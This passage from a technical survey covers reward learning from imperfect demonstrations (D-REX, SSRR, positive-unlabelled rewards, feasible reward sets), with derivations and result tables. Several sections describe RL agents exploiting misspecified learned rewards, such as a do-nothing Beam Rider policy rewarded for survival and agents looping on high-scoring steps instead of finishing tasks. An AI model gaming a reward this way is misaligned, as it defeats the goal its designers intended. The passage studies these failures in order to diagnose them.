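|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | – |
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
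| Pong | 14 | −10 | −5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. On Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, however, the survival bonus also beat the best demonstration, so those results are weak evidence that D-REX found the right goal. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence, because an agent can survive indefinitely in those games without playing. As with T-REX, the reported scores come from the best of three training runs, and choosing the best run requires the true reward.

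### A sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also prove when a learned policy must outperform the average demonstration. Suppose the learned reward is linear in some features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The condition is

J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ)

J is the return under the true reward, π* is the best policy and D is the set of demonstrations. The left side is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap, which must be large enough to leave room for improvement.

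The term ε_Φ is the largest difference in any one feature between the discounted feature counts of the best policy and those of the learned policy. The term ‖ε‖ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. Dividing by 1 − γ sums this error over the discounted future, and the factor of 2 is needed because the learned reward may both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the learned one.

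If γ is 0.95, the reward error is at most 0.01 and ε_Φ is 0.5, the right side is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A demonstrator whose return is 1 below the best meets the condition. With γ = 0.99, the right side rises to 2.5 and the guarantee no longer holds for this demonstrator, although the learned policy may still be better than the demonstrator.

The proof shows that the learned policy's own gap is at most the right side. The proof does not use rankings, so the condition applies to a reward learned by any method. The condition cannot be checked in practice, because every term depends on the unknown true reward. A worse demonstrator makes the left side larger, but may also provide worse data and so increase the errors on the right.

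### Fitting performance against noise

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not the distances between them. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) proves that, for three trajectories, minimising the ranking loss puts the middle return halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% then give the same pattern of returns as 0%, 50% and 100%. The proof lets each return vary freely, whereas a reward network ties together the returns of trajectories that visit similar states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a data set on which every reward that minimises this loss keeps a constant error.

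Chen and colleagues measured how performance fell with noise in ten Atari and robot environments. An S-shaped curve with four parameters fitted almost perfectly:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, c sets the height of the drop, x₀ sets its position, k sets its direction and steepness, and y₀ is the vertical offset. With c = 100, k = −10, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 0, performance is 95 at both 0% and 1% noise, 12 at 50% and about 0 at 100%. The halfway rule would give about 48 at both 1% and 50%.

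Their method, SSRR (self-supervised reward regression), first runs adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the rough reward, and fits the curve to these scores. It then trains a new reward to minimise

[R(τ) − σ(η)]²

averaged over the trajectories τ, where η is the noise level that produced each one. The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward, but if that reward favours the wrong behaviour altogether, the curve inherits the mistake. To make the rough reward more reliable on noisy behaviour, Chen and colleagues also add noise during the adversarial training.

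| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, the researchers trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which a user who didn't know the true reward could not do. The curve also explains only part of SSRR's advantage over D-REX. On Hopper, the D-REX reward's correlation with the true reward was −0.02 with cloned trajectories and 0.88 with trajectories from the noisy adversarial training, close to the 0.94 for SSRR. The curve mattered more on Ant, where the correlations were 0.20 for D-REX and 0.97 for SSRR when both used the same trajectories.

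With SSRR, a robot arm also learned a table tennis topspin stroke from five imperfect demonstrations. It succeeded in 75% of attempts, and its successful strokes were 32% faster than the demonstrations, with 40% more topspin.

### When more noise does not make behaviour worse

Adding noise to a cloned policy can improve it if the policy gets stuck. In Breakout, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and a cloned policy with no randomness may never do so. A few random actions restart the game, so performance need not fall steadily as noise increases from zero. D-REX avoided this problem on Atari by using 2% noise as its lowest level.

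A consistent mistake is harder to avoid. Suppose each state has one right action out of n, and the clone chooses it with probability β. The share of wrong actions at noise level ε is

(1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(n − 1)/n

Noise increases errors only in states where the clone does better than chance. With four actions and β = 0.7, the share of wrong actions rises from 30% without noise to 75% when every action is random. But in a state where the demonstrator always makes the same mistake, β is 0, and noise lowers the share from 100% to 75%. D-REX still ranks the less noisy behaviour higher, so it may learn to reward the mistake.

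*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) tested D-REX on a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of two boats. The learned reward did not clearly rise when the team captured a flag or fall when the opponents did. One cause was a rule D-REX took from T-REX, that the snippet from the better trajectory may not start earlier than the snippet it is compared with. This rule suits games in which players only make progress, but when both teams can score, it can rank the end of a badly lost game above the start of an even noisier one, when the score was still level.

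Crowley and colleagues' own method compares whole games and drops any pair in which the less noisy game had the lower score or the worse result. It also requires the reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at the start of any game, and lower at the end of a lost game. The learned reward followed the score much better, but the method needs a scoring rule, which D-REX does not. They did not train a policy on the learned reward. The boats they raced on a real river used the cloned policy, so that trial did not test the reward.

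### When the reward follows something that goes along with rank

Better players often survive longer, so a learned reward may favour long games instead of good play. Comparing snippets of equal length cannot rule this out, because adding a constant to the reward of every state changes both returns equally. The constant is harmless if episodes have a fixed length, but it matters when an agent can prolong them. T-REX and D-REX both mapped the learned Atari rewards to values between 0 and 1 before training a policy, so every extra step increased the return.

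*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) uses the T-REX likelihood to infer a distribution over rewards, then predicts the returns of several policies in Beam Rider. The predictions ranked a policy that did nothing above the best real policy. The best real policy had a predicted return of 57.6 and a true score of 2,587. The policy that did nothing ran for 99,994 steps, until the emulator stopped, and had a predicted return of 102.5 and a true score of 0. The distribution did show that this prediction was uncertain, since the 5th percentile of the predicted return for doing nothing was −1,557.

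The researchers easily repaired a similar fault in Breakout by adding two ranked trajectories: one from an agent that did nothing, ranked last, and one from a policy trained on the learned reward, ranked first. The predicted return for doing nothing fell from 41.2 to −5.0. D-REX applies the same remedy from the start, placing a few do-nothing trajectories at the bottom of its Atari rankings. Both repairs require someone to know which shortcut to rule out.

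A reward learned from many correct rankings can still produce agents that fail at the task. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) added noise to expert policies and ranked the trajectories by their true returns, which gave 52,326 correct pairs for each task. When a robot had to feed a person with a spoon, the learned reward put 98% of new pairs in the right order, but agents trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% under the true reward. Almost all the trajectories approached the face from the front, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head. When a robot arm had to reach a target, the learned reward ordered 97% of pairs correctly, but agents trained on it succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% under the true reward.

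The test pairs came from the same kinds of trajectories as the training pairs, so they could not reveal the fault. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data and asking for new comparisons during training.

### Demonstrators who are good at different things

Suppose driver A is good on motorways and poor in town, and driver B is the reverse. Each earns 2 for the part done well and 0 for the other, so their trips tie at 2. The trips would also tie if each driver earned 0 for the part done well and 2 for the part done poorly, so a learner cannot tell from the ranking which half of each trip to copy, however many times the drivers repeat their trips.

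If A were slightly better overall, cutting the trips into snippets would make the problem worse, because A's poor town driving would rank above B's good town driving. Adding a third driver who combined A's motorway driving with B's town driving would show that B is better in town, since this driver would rank above A and differ from A only there. Without such a driver, someone has to compare the parts separately or give each a confidence score.

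*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scores individual steps (state–action pairs) using only records of who produced them and an expert's judgement of at least one step. Its model assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, in different proportions. If good behaviour makes up 80% of one person's data and 20% of another's, a step that occurs only in good behaviour is four times as common in the first person's data. The method alternates between estimating these proportions and scoring the steps. It needs the expert's judgement because swapping "good" and "bad" would otherwise fit the data equally well. The model's assumption fails for drivers A and B, whose good behaviour differs but makes up the same share of each trip.

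## A few labelled demonstrations and many unlabelled ones

Researchers often have a few demonstrations that they know are good and a much larger pool of unknown quality. A driving instructor might record ten trips, while thousands of ordinary drivers record theirs. The instructor's trips leave out many road situations, but a model trained to copy everyone also copies their mistakes. If nobody has ranked the trips, researchers need another way to decide which parts of the pool to learn from.

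### Similar trajectories, similar rewards

An early attempt by Valko, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric, in *Semi-Supervised Apprenticeship Learning* (2012), looked for separate clusters of good and bad trajectories. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (first published in 2015), replaced it with a method called MESSI. They do not divide the pool into good and bad, because it may include near-experts and people with other goals. They assume only that trajectories with similar features should earn similar rewards, and choose the reward weights θ to maximise

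Σ log P(τ|θ) − κR(θ)

The sum runs over the good demonstrations, and κ sets the strength of the penalty

R(θ) = (1/2n) Σ s(τ,τ′) [θ·φ(τ) − θ·φ(τ′)]²

The sum runs over all pairs of the n trajectories, including the unlabelled ones, and φ(τ) is the vector of feature counts for trajectory τ. The similarity s(τ,τ′) = exp(−‖φ(τ) − φ(τ′)‖²/2σ) is close to 1 for similar trajectories and close to 0 for very different ones.

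Suppose σ is 0.1. Two trips that differ only by 0.4 in the share of time spent in the left lanes have a similarity of 0.45, while two that differ only by one collision have a similarity of 0.007. With equal weights on both features, the first pair pushes the lane weight down about 11 times as hard as the second pair pushes the collision weight down. The method therefore tends to give little weight to small differences that are common in the pool.

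This is useful when the expert has an irrelevant habit. In a test on a simulated four-lane motorway, the expert always kept left, although the true reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road. With one expert trajectory and 20 unlabelled ones, half of them from drivers with the true reward, MESSI outperformed ordinary maximum-entropy fitting on average over 50 runs. MESSI began to help when about 15% of the unlabelled trajectories came from drivers with the true reward. When none did, it performed worse than ignoring the unlabelled trajectories, and adding more of them made it worse still.

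Audiffren and colleagues used a much wider similarity function in this test, with σ = 5. If the feature counts lie between 0 and 1, as the scaling is meant to ensure, no pair has a similarity below 0.67. The penalty then mostly shrinks the weight of any feature that varies in the pool. They did not compare this penalty with an ordinary penalty on large weights, so it is unclear how much the similarity function contributed.

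### Predicting confidence scores

*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) starts with confidence scores for a few demonstrated steps. A score r is the probability that a step came from an optimal policy rather than a worse one. If a share α of the steps came from the optimal policy, weighting each step by r/α makes the data resemble a sample from that policy. For example, if α is one third, a step with a score of 0.9 counts as 2.7 steps and one with a score of 0.1 counts as 0.3.

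The first method, 2IWIL, trains a classifier to predict scores for the unlabelled pool, then runs GAIL on the weighted steps. It estimates α as the average of the given scores. Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the GAIL stage.

The second method, IC-GAIL, trains the agent without predicting scores. It mixes the agent's behaviour with the bad part of the data in the proportions α and 1 − α, and training continues until a classifier cannot distinguish this mixture from the demonstrations. Since the bad part is the same in both, the agent's behaviour must then match the good part. IC-GAIL represents the bad part by weighting the scored steps by 1 − r.

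The tests used simulated robots, with equal amounts of data from one optimal policy and two partly trained ones. Only 20% of the steps had scores. On a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for optimal, GAIL trained only on weighted scored steps reached about 0.2 on the two-legged Walker2d and at least 0.4 on the other robots. Both new methods did much better and came close to 1 on most robots. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but reached higher returns. Adding unlabelled data improved both methods.

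Adding random errors to the scores made little difference on the four-legged Ant. But random errors tend to average out, whereas a person who consistently mistakes fast driving for skilled driving would bias the result. The scores in these tests came from a classifier trained on the demonstration data, so the tests do not show how well human scores would work.

### Learning from good examples and a mixed pool

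Positive-unlabelled learning does not need scores. It treats the pool as a mixture in which a share η is good, and trains a classifier on the known good steps and the pool. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, write the classifier's expected error, or risk, as

R = η R⁺(good) + [R⁻(pool) − η R⁻(good)]

R⁺ is the average loss when the correct answer is "good", and R⁻ is the average loss when it is "bad". The first term covers the good part of the pool, and the bracket covers the bad part, for which there are no labelled examples. R⁻(pool) counts it as a mistake whenever the classifier accepts a pool step, even if the step is good. Subtracting η R⁻(good) removes the loss from the good steps.

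Suppose 30% of the pool is good, and a classifier accepts 90% of the known good steps and 34% of the pool. If each mistake costs 1, the risk is

0.3 × 0.10 + [0.34 − 0.3 × 0.90] = 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10

The classifier accepted 34% of the steps in the pool. Good steps make up 27 of those percentage points, so only 7 are mistakes. A method that labelled the whole pool as bad would count all 34 as mistakes and train the classifier to reject good behaviour.

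A neural network can push this risk estimate below zero by memorising the known good steps and rejecting the entire pool. The formula then gives 0 + [0 − 0.3] = −0.3, although a real error rate cannot be negative. The usual remedy is to keep the bracketed term from falling below zero, or below a small negative tolerance.

The result also depends on the assumed value of η. The table shows the risk of three classifiers under three assumptions when the true share is 30%. The lenient classifier accepts 41% of the bad steps.

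| Classifier | Known good steps accepted | Pool accepted | Risk, η = 0.1 | Risk, η = 0.3 | Risk, η = 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Accurate | 90% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Lenient | 95% | 57% | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

If η, the assumed share of good behaviour in the pool, is too low, rejecting everything looks best, and if it is too high, the lenient classifier does. Xu and Denil saw both effects when a simulated robot arm learned to lift an object. A low η made the classifier treat all behaviour as failure, and a high η made it treat all behaviour as success. Their pool was the agent's own attempts, so the true share of good behaviour rose as the agent learned. A fixed η of 0.5 worked best, but they found it by trial and error.

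*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to recorded data alone. Its method, ORIL, trains a classifier on half of the pool, uses the classifier's output as the reward for every recorded step, and then runs offline reinforcement learning. Each robot-arm task had 8,000 recorded attempts, about a quarter of them successful. The table below gives the returns for two tasks, in which 189 and 298 of the successful attempts served as the known good demonstrations.

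| Training method | Sliding a block | Stacking a toy banana |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copy the good demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Copy all the data | 103 | 210 |
| Learned reward, pool labelled as bad | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward, positive-unlabelled | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

In stacking, learning a reward raised the return 22 points above that from copying all the data, and the positive-unlabelled correction added another 25. In sliding, only the reward learned with the correction did better than copying the good demonstrations.

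Żołna and colleagues also doubled the size of some data sets by adding poor episodes. On a walking task, ORIL's score rose slightly from 829 to 836, while the score from copying every episode fell from 396 to 248. On a running humanoid, ORIL's score fell from 349 to 254, so adding poor episodes can still hurt its performance.

### When the expert set is also mixed

Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, consider the case where even the supposed expert demonstrations vary in quality. Their method, UID, has no known good examples, so it uses the agent's own behaviour as the known class. It assumes that a share α of the demonstrations resembles the agent's current behaviour, and subtracts that share from the full set. The agent receives more reward for behaviour that resembles the remaining demonstrations.

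Suppose 30% of the demonstrations are good and α is 0.7. If the agent at first always behaves badly, the subtraction removes all the bad demonstrations and leaves only good ones. When 20% of the agent's behaviour is good, just over half of what remains is good. When 30% of its behaviour is good, that share falls to 30%, the same as in the full set. Wang and colleagues call this selection self-paced, because the agent learns from the good demonstrations first and from the others later.

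Wang and colleagues prove that training settles only when the agent reproduces the whole set of demonstrations, including the bad ones. Ordinary GAIL settles at the same point, so UID's advantage must come from earlier in training or from the limits of the networks.

With 25% optimal data, UID raised GAIL's average return from 1,179 to 1,674 on Ant, from 2,159 to 3,276 on HalfCheetah and from 1,873 to 2,482 on Walker2d. On Ant, UID stayed ahead of GAIL as the optimal share fell from 50% to 16.7%. WGAIL, which estimates weights from the classifier and the agent's policy, was best at 50% but no better than GAIL below 25%. Setting α to 0.7 usually worked best across these shares, so UID does not seem to need a precise value.

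When most of the demonstrated behaviour is bad, the methods that suffer most are those that treat common behaviour as good. One such method in these tests, BCND, copies actions and weights each one by the probability that its current policy gives it. If 25% of the actions in some state are good, the first copy chooses well 25% of the time. That share falls to 10% after one round of weighting and to 4% after two. BCND did worse than plain copying in the tests once less than 25% of the data was optimal.

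### Scoring offline, then correcting online

Having mostly bad demonstrations is less harmful if something else identifies the good behaviour. Pan and colleagues use the demonstrators' identities to find it. In the offline stage, a network learns to predict who produced each step, which gives a score f for how likely the step is to be good. If the demonstrators' estimated shares of good steps become nearly equal, the method restarts.

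In the online stage, the agent practises with the reward −log(1 − f). The method keeps a set of the highest-scoring demonstration steps and updates the scores using this set and the agent's new behaviour, because the offline scores may be wrong in situations that only the agent reaches.

The tests used six demonstrators. Their good shares ranged from 10% to 90% (average 50%) in one test and from 5% to 15% (average 10%) in the other. The table lists the returns in that order.

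| Robot | GAIL, all data | GAIL, good steps only | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 1,387; 1,440 | 5,660; 5,542 | 6,085; 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,036; 3,163 | 9,278; 9,194 | 8,751; 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 77; 37 | 294; 244 | 305; 195 |
| Walker2d | 949; 738 | 3,703; 3,533 | 3,959; 2,962 |

The method did almost as well as a version of GAIL that had the good steps picked out for it in advance, and sometimes did better. But the data met the method's assumptions exactly, because the researchers built every record from one good policy and one bad one.

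The researchers also sized the high-scoring set to match the true average share of good steps. On Ant, where the true share was 10%, the return was 5,888 with the top 5% of steps, 5,932 with the top 10%, 3,663 with the top 15% and 1,757 with the top 20%. Underestimating the share is therefore much safer here than overestimating it, because the selected steps are still mostly good. In the positive-unlabelled risk, by contrast, the assumed share also affects the classifier's estimated error, so overestimating and underestimating it are both harmful.

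### Written critiques

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, judge each step with a short written critique instead of a single score. A task-specific program generates the critique, which covers how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how the movement should change. A small language model then learns to predict the critique from the state and action, using both expert and imperfect data.

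The policy learns by copying expert actions, with an extra loss:

max(0, loss of the expert's critique given the policy's action − its loss given the expert's action)

If the language model's loss on the expert's critique is 0.3 given the expert's action and 0.8 given the policy's action, the extra loss is 0.5. It is zero when the policy's action fits the critique at least as well as the expert's action does.

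On a task where a robot arm put a lid on a box, critiques raised the success rate from 54.8% to 80.4%. Reducing the critiques to a single reward gave 63.6%, but replacing them with categories for progress, quality and movement gave 82.0%. The gain on this task therefore came from having several kinds of judgement rather than from putting them into words.

Yang and colleagues also removed the separate expert set and selected stretches of behaviour that the program had rated as good. When 33% of the selected steps came from experts, critiques raised the success rate on the box task from 50.0% to 71.3%. At 87%, they raised it from 84.7% to 94.0%. In a task where the arm swept a block sideways, critiques helped with 23% expert data, but with 84% they reduced the success rate from 94.7% to 88.0%.

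The program contains much of the knowledge that a hand-written reward would need. Critiques written by o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, were a poor substitute on the box task. Success was 55.2% with them and 55.6% with randomly shuffled critiques. The o4-mini critiques agreed with the program's movement guidance only 18.8% of the time.

### Imitating well without finding the reward

MESSI infers a reward, with the usual ambiguities, while the critique method produces only a policy. ORIL and the adversarial methods train agents on a classifier's score, which acts as a reward during training but may not represent what the demonstrators wanted.

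When a classifier is trained on a fixed pool of demonstrations, the score it gives a state depends on the mix of people in the pool, even if the task is the same. Suppose good behaviour visits a state twice as often as bad behaviour does. If 30% of the pool is good, the probability that a visit to this state comes from good behaviour is 0.46. If 60% is good, it is 0.75.

In adversarial training, the classifier's score also depends on the agent. Once the agent's behaviour matches the demonstrations, a perfect classifier gives every step the same score, so a new agent trained on that score alone would have nothing to learn from. Xu and Denil therefore describe such a reward as a tool for imitation rather than an estimate of the environment's reward. They trained agents in scenes where the surrounding objects had different shapes from those in the demonstrations, and their method performed better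 than GAIL. But the task was still to lift the same object with the same arm, so the experiment tested robustness to changes in appearance.

Even correct scores do not guarantee good behaviour. With the reward −log(1 − f), a step with a score of 0.99 gets a reward of 4.6, and a step with a score of 0.5 gets 0.7. An agent may therefore keep repeating a few steps that are typical of good demonstrators instead of finishing the task. Pan and colleagues prove that their reward leads to the optimal policy only under a condition that rules out such repetition.

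A classifier's score, like the reward λ log π, may still be higher for the left passage after the food has moved to the right. MESSI can avoid this mistake if one of its features records whether the agent reached food, but not if its only features describe turns. A researcher can test for transfer by freezing the learned score, changing the environment and training an agent from scratch, much as Yu and colleagues did when they moved a barrier in their maze.

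## Bounding each demonstrator's error instead of modelling it

Most methods for imperfect demonstrations assume something about how mistakes arise, for example that they are random or that each person has a fixed bias. A researcher who trusts no such assumption can instead state the most that each demonstrator's mistakes could cost, and keep every reward that agrees with all of these limits. The result is a feasible reward set instead of a single reward. (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's policy-optimality model also limits the demonstrator's loss, but averages over possible limits with a prior.)

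### One optimal demonstrator and several worse ones

Demonstrators can differ in skill, as a racing team's professionals, test drivers and trainees do. In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) treat one demonstrator as optimal and assume a known upper bound ξ on each other demonstrator's suboptimality gap. A reward is feasible if it makes the optimal demonstrator's policy optimal and keeps every other demonstrator's gap within its bound, from any starting state.

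Suppose there are two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1, so each possible pair of rewards is a point in the unit square. The optimal demonstrator takes action 1, so r₁ ≥ r₂, which leaves half of the square. A second demonstrator, whose error is at most 0.2, takes action 2, so r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.2. This removes a triangle covering 32% of the square and leaves 18%.

When decisions follow one another, every feasible reward has the form

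r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − ζ(s,a)

Here ζ(s,a) is the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for the optimal demonstrator's actions and zero or more for all others. The bound on demonstrator i then requires

Σ d(s) πᵢ(a|s) ζ(s,a) ≤ ξᵢ, summed over states and actions

where d(s) is the discounted number of times the demonstrator visits state s. For example, if a trainee passes a corner four times, takes the wrong line half the time and has a bound of 1, each wrong line can cost at most 1/(4 × 0.5) = 0.5.

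The bounds restrict ζ but not v, so they don't reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping. An extra demonstrator adds no information if it behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if its bound is at least 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return. The most informative demonstrators are nearly optimal but act differently from the optimal one.

If the researcher instead knows the least that a demonstrator loses, clearly bad demonstrators are the most informative. In the two-action example, a minimum gap of 0.2 would leave only the 32% of the square that the upper bound removed, and a larger minimum would leave less. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) allows for both kinds of limit by using an interval. It scores each reward by how far the gap it implies falls outside that interval, so a near miss counts as a small fault instead of ruling the reward out. If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.3, a reward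 that implies a gap of 0.2 scores 0, and one that implies a gap of 0.35 scores 0.05.

A smaller feasible set can take more data to estimate. Poiani and colleagues assume that the researcher can query any state and action, and that each query returns a next state and one action from every demonstrator. They prove that, in the worst case, estimating the set with extra demonstrators takes at least as many queries as with the optimal one alone. When the bounds are small, the extra demonstrators add a requirement proportional to ξ²/p³, where ξ is the largest bound and p is the smallest nonzero probability with which any of them takes an action. When no bound exceeds p, sampling every state and action equally often is close to the best possible strategy.

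In a forest-management simulation with ten states, the bounds greatly reduced the largest possible loss from many wrong actions. However, the researchers calculated those bounds from the true reward, which a real user would not know.

### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

Kihyun Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all state–action pairs. They also scale each occupancy measure to sum to one, so a return is an average reward per step. If demonstrator k has occupancy measure d_k and bound ε_k, a reward r is feasible when some function v satisfies

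v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), for every state and action

(1 − γ) × (average of v over starting states) − Σ d_k(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ ε_k, for every demonstrator

The first line makes v at least as large as the best achievable value, so the second line limits each demonstrator's gap. Both lines are linear in r and v, so a standard linear programme can search the set.

Each new demonstrator adds one constraint, so the set can never grow. It shrinks exactly when some reward still in the set gives the new demonstrator a gap above its bound. A condition that is easier to check, and always sufficient, is

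ε′ < α/n

where ε′ is the new bound, n is the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of the new demonstrator's time spent elsewhere. To see why, consider a reward that is equal on the n visited pairs and zero elsewhere. It makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal but costs the new one α/n. If the earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere, its bound must be below 0.002.

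Kim and colleagues measure how close the set is to the right one by the largest gap, G, that the truly optimal policy has under any reward in the set. They prove two limits on G, both of which assume that the bounds are correct. One uses demonstrators near the optimum:

G ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

Here d* is the optimal policy's occupancy measure, and d and ε can belong to one demonstrator or be weighted averages over several. If a demonstrator spends 2% of its time on the wrong state–action pairs, the distance is 0.04, so with a bound of 0.03, G is at most 0.07.

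The other theorem does not require a near-optimal demonstrator. Under any reward, a demonstrator's gap is the optimal policy's gap plus the amount by which the demonstrator trails that policy. If a reward gives the optimal policy a gap above δ, and some demonstrator trails that policy by more than ε − δ, then the demonstrator's gap exceeds its bound ε and the reward is infeasible. For example, if δ is 0.05 and a demonstrator's bound is 0.2, a reward that gives the optimal policy a gap of 0.06 and leaves the demonstrator 0.16 behind it is infeasible, because the demonstrator's gap would be 0.22. If every reward that gives the optimal policy a gap above δ is ruled out in this way, G is at most δ. The theorem also requires each demonstrator used to rule out a reward to have a bound within δ of its actual gap under some reward that makes the optimal policy optimal.

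Kim and colleagues describe this condition as sufficient coverage, but demonstrators can visit everything between them and still not meet it. In the earlier example, one driver is good on motorways and poor in town, and the other is the reverse. Suppose half of all decisions occur in each place, and the true reward is 0.5 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one. The best return is 0.5 and each driver's return is 0.25, so both have a gap of 0.25. A reversed reward, which gives 0.5 only for wrong actions, also leaves both drivers with a gap of 0.25. Even exact bounds therefore keep the reversed reward in the set, although the truly optimal policy has a return of 0 under it. A third driver who acts rightly 60% of the time in both places would have a gap of 0.2 under the true reward and 0.3 under the reversed one, so a bound of 0.2 on this driver's gap would exclude the reversed reward.

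### When the majority is wrong

Kim and colleagues construct cases in which likelihood-based methods keep a large error while G is close to zero. In one case, the first of two actions is better. A good demonstrator takes it 95% of the time and has a bound of 0.05. Several bad demonstrators always take the second action and have a bound of 1, which excludes no reward. The good demonstrator's bound alone ensures that no feasible reward favours the second action by more than 0.053.

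Maximum-entropy fitting instead adds up the evidence from all the demonstrators. If they all have an inverse temperature of 1, three bad ones are enough to put the entire reward on the wrong action. Setting the inverse temperatures according to the bounds makes the fit more robust, but enough bad demonstrators can still outweigh the good one. With values of 10 for the good demonstrator and 0.01 for the bad ones, it takes about 1,900 bad demonstrators to make the fitted reward favour the wrong action by 0.5. Estimating the inverse temperatures from the data would not help either, because the likelihood would be higher with the majority modelled as careful and the good demonstrator as erratic.

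One counterexample to ranking methods such as T-REX has three actions. A good demonstrator always takes the best action, two mediocre ones nearly always take the second, and a bad one always takes the third. The ranking places each of the first three demonstrators above the bad one but does not compare them with each other. In two of the three comparisons, the higher-ranked demonstrator nearly always takes the second action, so the fitted reward function assigns all the reward to that action.

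This case is weaker evidence against ranking methods than it seems, because the bounds show that the good demonstrator is optimal, while the ranking doesn't compare it with the two mediocre ones. If the ranking also placed the good demonstrator above them, the same loss would put all the reward on the best action.

### Tests on portals and arithmetic

The main experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with one destination and 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one series, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to 20. In the other series, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others'. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives the optimal policy's gap under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

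| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The feasible-set method did much better, especially when no demonstrator knew more than one portal. But a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues did not report how well an agent trained on the inferred reward would do under the true reward.

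It is also unclear how much the bounds contributed. Every demonstrator had a bound of 0.1, whatever its skill. No gap can exceed the largest reward in any state–action pair, so the bounds exclude only rewards that put more than 0.1, a tenth of the total, on a single pair. An even split across the grid's 2,000 pairs would give each 0.0005. The bounds can still matter, because the rule for choosing a reward from the set tends to favour concentrated rewards, but the experiment did not test that rule without the bounds.

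The second experiment used arithmetic questions that required one to five tool calls to add, subtract, multiply, divide or take powers. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from 2024, to score solutions, then measured how often it scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. The rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. The average over different numbers of demonstrators was 70.2%, compared with 32.3% for maximum-entropy fitting.

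This comparison favours the feasible-set method, which also received a set of baseline solutions and searched for a score that ranked the demonstrators above them. Every tool name in those baselines was "unknown", so the method had examples of exactly the error the demonstrators made. Maximum-entropy fitting had no such examples and treated "unknown" as the demonstrators' usual choice.

### Choosing one reward from the set

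As in the policy-optimality model, a constant reward gives every demonstrator a gap of zero, so no upper bound can exclude it. A linear programme that looks for any feasible reward may return this one. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that maximises

average return of the demonstrators − return of a baseline policy

The baseline should be clearly worse than the demonstrators, and a policy that acts at random is adequate if nothing better is available. A constant reward gives the demonstrators and the baseline the same value, so the rule excludes it whenever some feasible reward gives the demonstrators a higher value than the baseline.

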